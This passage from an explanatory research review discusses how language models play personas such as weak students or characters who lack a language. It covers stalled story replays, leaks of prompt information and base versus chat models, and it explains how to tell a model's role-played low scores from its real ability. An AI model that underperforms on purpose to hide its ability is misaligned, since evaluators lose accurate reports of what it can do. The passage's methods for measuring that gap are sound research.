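The replayed stories tended to stall. The original authors resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 stories, while only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. In one original script, a secretary accepts an offer that would save her cousin, but under all six models she neither accepts nor refuses it. The same scaffold program decided the consequences of actions and the end of each replay for every model, so it may have caused part of the stalling. GPT-5.5 strayed even further from the original plots when it played whole stories without personas, so the personas did move events forward, though much less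 than the original authors did.

### Why the underlying model comes through

Vague instructions account for part of the gap. In early trials by Senthil Kumar and colleagues, models gave identical answers whether a single sentence described the student as performing above or below average, whereas the detailed description lowered most models' scores. In Zhang's experiment, adding a sentence that said the character did not speak the language reduced leaks by 33 points. But o1 still scored 99.0% with the full description of a weak student. Llama 3.3 70B barely responded to a prompt that specified how many questions the reader should get right, although Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within about 7 points of the pupils with the same prompt.

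The fifth-grade prompt also has a less obvious flaw, which is that it specifies the answer of a "typical" pupil. Suppose that 69% of pupils answer each question correctly. The typical answer is then always right, and a model that gives it every time scores 100%. To score 69%, the model would have to answer 31% of the questions wrongly, with nothing in the prompt to indicate which ones a particular pupil would miss. A prompt that described one child's gaps in vocabulary would be better. This flaw probably doesn't fully explain the results, because a model that always gave the most common answer should do worst on the questions most pupils miss, but the correlations with difficulty were low.

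Post-training may be part of why models struggle to play a weak student or an ignorant character, because it rewards correct and helpful answers that such a persona should not give. The self-corrections of o1 fit this explanation, as does the increase in Llama's accuracy under its worst persona after training on verifiable answers. A cleaner test is to compare a base model with the chat model made from it. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, using seven pairs of models that continued human conversations.

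The base models' text was closer to what people had written. In one task, the models played travellers with a private list of wishes. People and base models mentioned about one wish per message, while chat models averaged between 2.8 and 6.6. When an assistant asked how the traveller was, the person and the base model said they were fine, but the chat model immediately requested places with outdoor seating and COVID precautions. This resembles the leaks in Zhang's scenes, where the model also used information from its prompt when a person would have kept quiet.

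Kang and colleagues also write that base models reproduce many typical human errors and false beliefs, though usually less often than people do, and that both base and chat models struggle to "unknow" things. They give no measurements for either claim. If they are right, post-training worsens the problem but did not create it, since nobody rewarded the base model for being correct. Post-training may also help. The commercial models that kept secrets best had all gone through it, but we can't tell from Zhang's experiment which part of their training made the difference.

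Models can suppress what they know, contrary to the remaining explanation, but many do so unreliably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got nearly three quarters of its answers wrong after revising them to suit the weak student. Gemma 4 31B kept a secret in one layout and revealed it in another with the same weights. Holding back the right knowledge is harder. A model playing a fifth-grader should miss the questions that a ten-year-old would miss, and none of the methods in the reading study came close to that.

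None of these studies compared a base model with its chat and reasoning versions on the Norwegian reading test. Doing so would help to separate these explanations, especially if each simulated pupil had a specific profile.

### Weak performance in role and actual ability

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 27.0% as the weak student reflects how it played the role and is little evidence of its ability in mathematics. In the same role, o1 solved 99% of the problems, which it could not have done without the ability to solve them. A score in role is therefore a lower limit on ability, after allowing for lucky guesses. On the Norwegian reading test, guessing alone would score 38%.

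A character's silence about the Spanish conversation is just as ambiguous, because the model may be withholding what was said or may be unable to read Spanish. Zhang therefore tested separately whether each model could translate the sentences. In the Qwen3.5 family, leaks increased with model size, from 14 points at 0.8 billion parameters to 83 at 9 billion, so a low leak rate can also indicate a weak model.

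When the program withholds the text, as in the four-fact method, the model may answer wrongly only because it lacked the necessary fact. If the model misreads a heart tracing while playing Vos as a first-year student, a researcher can test whether it can read the tracing by giving it the same tracing and information without the persona.
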